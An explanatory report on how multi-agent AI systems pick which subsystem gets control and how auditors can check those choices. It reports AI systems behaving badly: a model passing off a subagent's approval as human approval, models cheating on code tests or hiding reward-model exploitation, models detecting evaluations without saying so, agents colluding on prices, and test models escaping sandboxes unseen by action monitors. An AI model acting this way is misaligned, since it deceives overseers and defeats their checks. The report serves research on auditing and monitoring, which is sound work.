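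A contestant's chance of winning a match is its bid divided by the sum of the two bids, and the winner carries that sum into the next match. Suppose contestants bidding 4 and 2 meet in one match, and contestants bidding 3 and 1 meet in another. The contestant bidding 4 wins its first match with probability 4/6. It then carries 6 into the final against an opponent carrying 4, and wins with probability 6/10. Its overall chance is 4/6 × 6/10 = 4/10, which is its share of all the bids. The order of the matches doesn't change this chance.

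That property depends on how the tournament adds up the bids. Processors can mark information as good or bad with a positive or negative number. If matches compared the size of the signed totals, neighbours with +100 and −100 would cancel out, and neither could reach the broadcast. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024), a later paper on the model, explains that chance plays a part because, if the highest bid always won, a slightly lower bid would never get through.

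Each processor contains a learning procedure that uses later feedback to correct its bids. The procedure raises future bids if the processor lost to information that the procedure rates as less valuable, and lowers them if the processor won but a losing piece of information later turned out to be more valuable.

This helps processors that bid too high or too low, as long as they correct themselves. But if ten processors each bid 1 and one starts bidding 10, its share of broadcasts rises from 10% to 53%, and it gives up nothing in return. Each processor also uses its own procedure to assess whether its information was more valuable, so a biased procedure could keep raising bids it should lower.

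### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to ask each subsystem how likely it is to be right and reward the accuracy of its answer. The reward must be designed carefully, because some scoring rules encourage exaggeration. Suppose an agent believes its program has a 70% chance of passing all tests. If the agent gained points equal to its stated confidence when the program passed and lost as many when it failed, it would expect 0.28 points from saying 70% and 0.4 from saying 100%.

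A proper scoring rule gives an agent its best expected score when it reports the probabilities it believes. Log loss, for example, is a penalty of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the agent assigned to what happened.

| Stated chance of passing | Penalty if it passes | Penalty if it fails | Average penalty if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
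| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

Saying 90% lowers the penalty when the program passes, but the larger penalty for failure outweighs this. The average penalty is always lowest when the stated chance equals the true one.

An orchestrator can use such penalties to decide how far to trust each agent, much as the brain seems to track the recent errors of planning and habit. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that orchestrators should keep probabilities for the outcomes that matter and update them with Bayes' rule, even if the agents don't reason that way. In their main example, an orchestrator estimates how likely a program is to pass all its tests. It can consult agents that write code, find similar programs or check for security problems. Records of past tasks show how often programs passed after each agent sent a particular kind of message.

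If passing and failing were equally likely at the start, each message changes the odds of passing as follows:

new odds = old odds × (odds suggested by the message)^*α*

The weight *α* is higher for agents with a better record. Suppose the odds are even and a message suggests an 80% chance of passing, or odds of 4 to 1. With *α* at 1, the orchestrator's estimate rises to 80%. With *α* at 0.5, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%. The orchestrator queries another agent only if the answer is likely to improve its decision enough to justify the resources used.

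Papamarkou and colleagues suggest basing *α* on each agent's total log loss. But their formula adds a loss every time the orchestrator consults an agent, so it penalises agents that answer often. An accurate agent with an average loss of 0.1 over 100 questions has a total loss of 10, so it would get less weight than an agent that guessed on two questions and has a total of about 1.4. Comparing average losses would avoid this. The paper presents its examples as starting points for design and doesn't test them.

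Agents that share a model or a source are a harder problem. If two agents each suggest a probability of 80% and the orchestrator treats them as independent, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second agent only repeated the first, the estimate should have stayed at 80%. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend giving such agents less weight. They also warn that agents can systematically overestimate their own success, so the orchestrator should check their estimates against results. Reliability weights can correct for an agent's overconfidence without making the agent honest. It has a reason to be honest only if it gains from being trusted, for example because its training rewards influence.

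### Agents as coalitions

AI researcher Richard Ngo, formerly at OpenAI, proposed in 2025 that an agent is a coalition of parts that cooperate and compete. In standard theory, an ideal agent has one utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. When two such agents merge, the combined agent maximises a weighted average of their utilities.

In Ngo's example, Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible. If they merge into one agent that gives Alice's utility more weight, she gets all the cake, and if it gives Bob's more weight, he does. With equal weights, the merged agent is indifferent to how the cake is divided. Alice and Bob also each have a reason to lie about what they want. Ngo therefore looks for incentive-compatible procedures, in which each member does best by following the rules honestly, such as "I cut, you choose".

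Ngo suggests that members settle disagreements about facts through prediction markets, where they bet on what will happen, and choose actions through auctions. They would settle disagreements about goals by voting, because no later observation can show which goal was right and a market would therefore have no way to decide which bets to pay out.

The auctions come from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). Each competing hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward, which serves as its bid. The highest bidder wins, pays its bid and receives the reward the action brings. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns. One that bids 0.9 and receives 0.5 loses 0.4 per win, so three wins reduce a balance of 2 to 0.8, too little to bid 0.9 again. Small allowances let failed hypotheses bid again occasionally. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that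 under these rules any average overestimation disappears in the long run.

One critic objected that such a coalition would be unstable because its members might choose a leader at random, which would leave an ordinary agent with one utility function. A reply in the same discussion was that a random leader is far from the best deal available. That depends on the conflict. In the cake example, a random leader is no worse on average than an even split, because each person expects half the cake either way. But if a compromise would give each member 80% of what it wants, and a rival's leadership would give it nothing, a random leader would give each only 50% on average.

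The person who replied still thought the idea needs much more mathematics before it can be a meaningful theory of agency. From an earlier discussion of the proposal, *Scott Garrabrant rejects the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives axiom* includes the worry that many members would weigh in on every decision. The speculative reply there is that members with an open say may negotiate compromises, whereas members kept apart compete to get around the barriers.

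Ngo favours choosing goals by drawing one vote at random, which encourages members to agree on a compromise before the draw. But Ngo acknowledges that members can win larger concessions by starting with extreme demands, so the procedure doesn't fully reward honesty.

### Honest bids for the wrong payment

An honest bid equals what the bidder expects to gain, so it reflects the owner's goal only if the payment does. Suppose a company wants the faults its customers report to be repaired, but pays its agents 1 unit for every complaint they close. One agent repairs faults and closes 70% of its complaints. Another convinces customers that nothing is wrong and closes 90%. In a second-price auction, they honestly bid 0.7 and 0.9, and the second agent wins because it has the highest worth by the system's own objective, even though it is misaligned with what the company wants.

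Bidders can also gain from dishonest bids if they cooperate. In the auction with values of 0.9 and 0.7, the second subsystem could agree to bid 0. The first would then win for nothing and gain 0.9 instead of 0.2, and the two could share the gain. The better subsystem would still win that turn. But under the payment rule that worked best for Chang and colleagues, the subsystem that acted just before them would receive nothing from the sale, even if it had done useful preparatory work. The system could then learn to stop doing that work.

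Bankruptcy doesn't always remove groups of agents that collude. Qi and colleagues show that a single agent that bids more than it earns from its turns eventually runs out of money. But payments between members of a cartel cancel out, so the cartel can survive if it at least breaks even with everyone else, and it may become a monopoly. Language models may collude without being told to. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) cites simulations in which GPT-4 agents acting as firms drifted above competitive prices without communicating, and nearly reached cartel prices when they could communicate. Those agents were setting prices for goods, so it is less clear how readily agents would collude over control.

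Delayed rewards are difficult because an agent must stay solvent until they arrive. Payments from later agents can help, but only if those agents recognise the value of unfinished work. Suppose an agent has 10 units and pays 2 per turn to prepare an experiment. If nobody bids for the half-prepared experiment, the agent runs out of money after five turns, even if the result would have brought in 1,000 on the twentieth. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately count only the reward from the present decision, so in their auction an honest bid can win for an action that brings a high reward now but does harm later.

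A scoring rule can't reliably reward bids about some outcomes. It works for "this program will pass its tests" because someone can run the tests, but no such test exists for "this advice was kind". Papamarkou and colleagues suggest that human ratings can sometimes replace a direct check. An honest bid would then predict the rating, which can itself be wrong. In Wen and colleagues' study, for example, readers accepted most of a trained model's wrong answers. Ngo's coalition members vote instead, which doesn't require a measured outcome, but the result would follow the owner's goal only if the owner also had a vote that the other members couldn't outweigh.

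## How can one audit who won and whether it should have?

Rules that reward honest bids can fail, so someone still has to check which subsystem got control and whether it should have. Evidence that answers one question in this check may not help answer another. For example, a log can show which agent acted without showing whether a different agent would have done better.

### Who had control?

The basic record is a decision log, which lists the candidates for each decision, their bids, the winner and what happened next. A router's log can be short because the router makes one choice per input, but an orchestrator's log has to follow the work through several agents. In TrustFork, the benchmark that planted a risky subagent in a team, one subagent could win the task while others checked its work or gave the decisive advice. A log that recorded only who ran the final command would miss most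 of these contributions.

Suppose one agent misreads a file and reports that a folder is only a backup. A second agent copies the claim into a plan, and a third deletes the folder. The third agent did the damage, but it would have left the folder alone if the first had read the file correctly. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the agent and step at fault.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the standard definition of the step at fault. For each step *i*, Δᵢ is 1 if correcting that step would have turned the failure into a success, and 0 if not. The decisive error is the earliest step that qualifies:

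*i*\* = min{*i* : Δᵢ = 1}

Correcting any of the three steps would have saved the folder, so the definition picks the first agent's mistake.

A common test for attribution methods is Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs. Of these, 58 come from a hand-designed team of agents and 126 from teams that a program assembled. Experts agreed on the agent and step to blame in each run over several rounds of review. The simplest methods show a language model the log, all at once or step by step, and ask where the run went wrong. *AgenTracer* trains a small model on runs with planted faults and on replays of failed runs. Liao and colleagues trace which information each step passed to later ones, choose up to four possible causes, and ask a language model whether fixing each one would have prevented the failure.

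| Method | Right agent, hand-designed teams | Right step, hand-designed teams | Right agent, assembled teams | Right step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| *AgenTracer* | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

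The simple methods often found the right agent but rarely the right step, and on the assembled teams they identified the step less often than guessing would. The best method still misses the step in half to two-thirds of runs. It uses a language model to judge whether a correction would have worked, without rerunning anything, and the experts who labelled the dataset also relied on judgement.

*Who&When Pro* avoids that uncertainty by creating 12,326 failures deliberately. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step and then inserts one error, so the step at fault is known in advance. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program on about half of these failures to rank the steps of a run by how likely each was to be at fault, based on its wording. On runs it had not seen, the program picked the faulty step 90.9% of the time. On naturally occurring failures,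 the same method was right 27.1% of the time on one set and 37.5% on another.

That drop may come partly from having far fewer natural failures to train on (218 and 126), but planted errors may also be easier to spot. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, accuracy on planted errors fell only to 86.8%, so the program could find most of them with little information about what the agents were doing. On agent systems left out of its training, the program found the step at fault 49.0% of the time, no better than always blaming the last step (49.4%). A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a company's own failures.

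Some failures have no single culprit, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores methods against several defensible explanations of the same run. In the folder example, an auditor could reasonably blame the third agent for deleting something without looking inside. Letting the judge investigate seems to help. *Verifying the Verifiers* gave model judges a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) where they could run code and tests from failed programming tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best judge's agreement with people was 0.833, and people's agreement with one another was 0.929. Weaker judges too often attributed the agent's failures to defects in the task.

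Failure attribution also starts only after somebody notices a failure. The TrustFork run in which a subagent used a destructive clean-up tool ended as a success, so a search through failed runs would miss it.

Counting how often a suspect appears in failed runs can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, looked at how malicious instructions reached agents in a safety benchmark. Responses from services carried 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks, but 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify also used that route. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for services as for local files, with a plausible range from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data can't show which route is more dangerous. An auditor who finds one subagent in most failed runs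 should also check how often it takes part in successful runs.

### Did the winner do the work?

The subsystem that gives the final answer may only be passing on what another subsystem computed. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a test for whether this is happening. In the paper's example, somebody asks a network, "Where is the football?" One module in the network stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is.

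The first module could send the holder's name, and the second could look up where that person is, which He and Wu call recombination. This is the kind of use that global workspace theory predicts for a broadcast. Or the message could already contain the location, and the second module could just repeat it, which they call relay.

Accuracy can't distinguish the two cases, because the network gives the right answer in both. Ablating the channel between the modules can't distinguish them either. The second module has no information of its own about who has the football, so the network fails without the message in both cases.

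He and Wu instead replace the message with one from a different input. In the first input, Bill is in the hospital and Jeff, who has the football, is in the room. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They run the network on the first input but insert the first module's message from the second input. If the other module ignores the message, the answer is still "room". If it relays a finished answer, the answer is "kitchen". If the message means "Bill" and the other module looks Bill up in its own memory, the answer is "hospital".

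If Bill had been in the kitchen in both inputs, relay and recombination would each have produced "kitchen", and the swap would have shown only that the message had some effect.

To check the test, He and Wu built small networks in which they knew where the computation happened. Two could only relay and two had to recombine, and the test identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases. They then applied it to four copies of a language model with 6.9 million parameters, whose modules could communicate only through a shared workspace. The models gave the recombined answer in 97.2% of cases (1,990 of 2,048) after the swap and in 0.4% without it. After the swap, they relayed in 1.0% of cases and kept the original answer in 0.7%.

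He and Wu then left the foreign message in place but restored the queries that the second module had originally sent to its own memory. The original answer returned in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases, which showed that the message had determined whose record the module looked up.

Networks of the same design can divide the work differently. He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their training data. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed when the workspace was off. But the swap showed that one relayed in 511 of 512 cases and the other recombined in all 512. In another design, one module could read every record and did all the work itself. Replacing everything its workspace broadcast changed none of 2,048 answers, so a system can be built with a global workspace and hardly use it.

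Ablation can also make a working channel look unused. When He and Wu gave two models a second route between the modules, cutting the workspace reduced their correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512, because the other route took over. Swapping the message changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined answer, while random noise of the same size changed only 3 and 2.

The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. He and Wu had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct write a name and later look up that name's code in a table. Swapping the internal representation of the name raised recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The effect may have been smaller because information in a pretrained model can travel by routes that the researchers haven't found. They also chose a task where they knew where the message would be. Nobody yet knows where to make the equivalent swap for most of what a large model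 does, and He and Wu suggest the workspace-like activity found in Claude as a natural next target. Teams of agents should be easier to test, because their messages are text that an auditor can replace.

### Would a loser have done better?

A log contains results only for the winner of each case, and comparing agents on the cases they won can be badly misleading. Suppose two equally good agents each solve 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. An arbiter gives A 300 easy and 650 hard cases, and gives B 40 easy and 10 hard. A solves 675 of 950, or 71%, and B solves 44 of 50, or 88%. B appears to be 17 points better only because a larger share of its cases were easy.

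Random choice removes this problem. If a router always picks A, an auditor can have it send 50 of the next 1,000 cases to B, chosen at random. Suppose A then succeeds in 665 of 950 cases (70%) and B in 42 of 50 (84%). Chance alone decided which cases B received, so the gap of 14 points is a fair estimate of how much better B is on average. Its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30/950 + 0.84 × 0.16/50) ≈ 0.054

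or about 5 points. The true gap probably lies between 3 and 25 points, so B is very likely better, though perhaps not by much. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from B's small share. With 200 cases for B and the same success rates, the standard error would drop to about 3 points.

The downside of the trial is that B may do some of the work worse. If B had succeeded only half the time, giving it 50 cases would have caused about ten extra failures in a thousand cases.

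B may be the wrong choice for some cases even if its average is better. B's 42 successes might consist of 29 out of 30 on programming and 13 out of 20 on legal questions, while A solves 63% of the programming cases and 80% of the legal ones. The right change would then be to send B only the programming cases. But 20 legal cases are too few to be sure that B is worse at law, so an auditor who wants a separate answer for each subject needs a larger trial.

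The auditor may prefer to give B more of the cases where mistakes are cheap. This works as long as the log records the probability of each choice. Say B gets a 20% chance at each of 200 programming cases and a 2% chance at each of 800 others. It receives 40 and 16, and succeeds in 36 and 8. Its raw success rate is 44 out of 56, or 79%, but programming is heavily over-represented. Dividing each group's successes by the probability of selection gives

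36/0.20 + 8/0.02 = 180 + 400 = 580

so B would be expected to solve about 580 of the full 1,000 cases, or 58%. An arbiter that already picks winners partly at random, as a softmax rule does, produces data for this calculation without a special trial. If the log leaves out the probabilities, nobody can do the correction later.

Random trials are unsafe where one bad choice can cause irreversible harm. In TrustFork, the harm from a completed dangerous action almost always remained. An auditor shouldn't give a subagent of doubtful reliability access to a company's live database to measure how often it deletes data, or randomly choose which model sets a patient's dose.

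Alternatively, the auditor can replay a decision by saving the system's state just before it, restoring that state in a sandbox, giving control to the losing subsystem and watching what happens. This is easy for a router inside a language model, since trying other experts on the same token only takes more computation. For agents, the saved state has to include their files, tools and history.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history needs a test in which the researcher restores the same state, changes only the suspected cause and lets the agent continue. They cite an experiment, ChainSWE, in which programming agents tried to fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair began from a correct version of the program, and 36.5% when it began from the results of earlier repairs. An auditor who read only the log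 of a later repair might have blamed the agent for a problem it had inherited.

The agent's altered history must match its restored environment. If an auditor removes a file deletion from the log but leaves the file missing, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen.

A restored copy can also differ from the original in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

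The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Every copy restarted the sequence from the same wrong place, so comparing copies could not reveal the error. Checking outcomes would also have missed it, because the final scores never differed. Saving the position fixed the error. Because a fixed script chose the actions, the experiment doesn't show how much such an error would change what a language model does. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a company's servers, in which case the auditor has to run both versions many times and compare the spread of results.

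### Did the bid track the evidence?

A winner can do well by luck, so an auditor also needs to know whether the bids that put it in charge were related to its accuracy. When the bid is a stated confidence, the basic check is calibration. About 90% of the answers an agent gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

Suppose an agent gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and gets 60 right in each group. It is overconfident by 30 points in the first group and accurate in the second, so its average calibration error is 15 points. A worse problem, which calibration error doesn't measure, is that the agent is no more likely to be right when it says 90% than when it says 60%, so an arbiter gains nothing by favouring its more confident answers. If the agent said 60% every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its bids would be just as useless. The auditor should therefore also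 check that success rises with confidence.

Both checks need results for losing bids. Winning bids can be far too high even when every bidder is right on average, as in the earlier contest between eleven subsystems, so an auditor who looked only at winners would wrongly conclude that accurate bidders overbid. Assigning cases at random avoids this error because it shows how a bidder performs on inputs where its bid would have lost.

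Even a calibrated bid may win for the wrong reason if the arbiter responds to something other than the bid, such as a name. An auditor can test for this by hiding or swapping the names and keeping everything else the same. TrustFork ran this kind of test by swapping names, although the models behind the names may have changed too.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a cleaner test by Chen and colleagues, who gave models wrong claims in mathematical and logical reasoning. They presented each claim in the same words, either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or stored memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they weren't presented as the model's own thoughts. The source of a claim can be useful evidence on a question of fact, but it doesn't affect whether a step in a proof is valid, so the label should have made no difference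 here.

An arbiter that ignored all its inputs would pass a label test, so the auditor also needs the opposite test, which keeps the label and changes the evidence. If a subagent reports that a program passed its tests, the auditor can change "passed" to "failed" and see whether the orchestrator still acts on the advice. An orchestrator that responds to names but not to test results is giving control based on reputation.

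### Is the winner aligned?

A randomized trial can rank agents only by the outcome it measures. The company described earlier paid its agents for each complaint they closed, and so favoured the agent that talked customers out of complaining over the one that repaired faults. A trial that counted closed complaints would favour the same agent, even if it were statistically sound. If the company instead asked customers a month later whether the fault was gone, the agent that repaired faults would rank higher.

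Outcomes are less useful for auditing a model that behaves badly only in rare situations, or only when its input suggests nobody is checking. Researchers have therefore tried to read a model's aims from its internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens to two models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The lens lists words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to write.

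The first model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and later safety training had only partly corrected it. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary programming requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers. As the model began its reply, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". In a comparison model, it showed "code", "request" and "prompt" at the same point. On requests unrelated to programming, the lens showed no sign of the problem, which is consistent with the model misbehaving only in programming.

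The second model had learned to cater to supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model's readout for any prompt, and an older readout method found neither word in the misaligned model.

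The researchers knew what the models were hiding, so they could choose which words to count. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which words to look for. The words also may not show an intention. In the first model, many of them appeared after it had been trained only on documents about cheating, before any training rewarded it for cheating, so they may partly reflect those documents.

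The lens also found warning signs in models that had not been deliberately misaligned. During a test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had a subagent approve one of its actions, then used the approval as if a person had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared in the readout while the model wrote the message. A decision log would have revealed the problem only if it recorded who gave the approval.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the readout contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a test. Gurnee and colleagues removed the activity linked to such words. The model then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most runs it still refused on ethical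 grounds. So recognising the test was one cause of its good behaviour, and an auditor who had seen only the original runs would have rated the model too highly.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens can miss well-practised behaviour, as well as ideas that have no single-token name. Such behaviour can run without entering the activity that the lens reads, so if a model has cheated often enough to do it automatically, the lens might miss the cheating.

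An independent test found a larger gap. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention testing in its written reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers, and in 94.3% when the model was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated.

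Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether internal readouts could predict the symbol before it appeared. They scored each readout by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen answer with the symbol above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. They tried ten simple detectors, 22 ways of scoring the lens's words, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about internal activity. None consistently beat guessing, although the model was reacting to fairly obvious cues. They set up each method on the original model and applied it to the retrained one, which may have made the methods somewhat less accurate.

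Other hidden states seem easier to detect. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares ways to separate lies about a hidden goal from honest answers in eight models trained to have such goals. Internal readouts had median scores of 0.89 to 0.94 on the same kind of scale, but the models' own reports scored 0.91, so the readouts added little in this case. The internal probes did worst, at 0.60 to 0.64, on a model that deliberately underperformed in mathematics.

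When internal readouts are unreliable, an auditor can still read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this is becoming less informative because models can notice a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Over the same two models, the share of runs in which the model mentioned the test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

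AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. One reason is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take those students about 6 minutes.

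This trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing their steps down. Training by reward or on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals.

Monitoring a model's actions instead of its reasoning helps, but it has limits too. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only what they did. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The Mythos model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.
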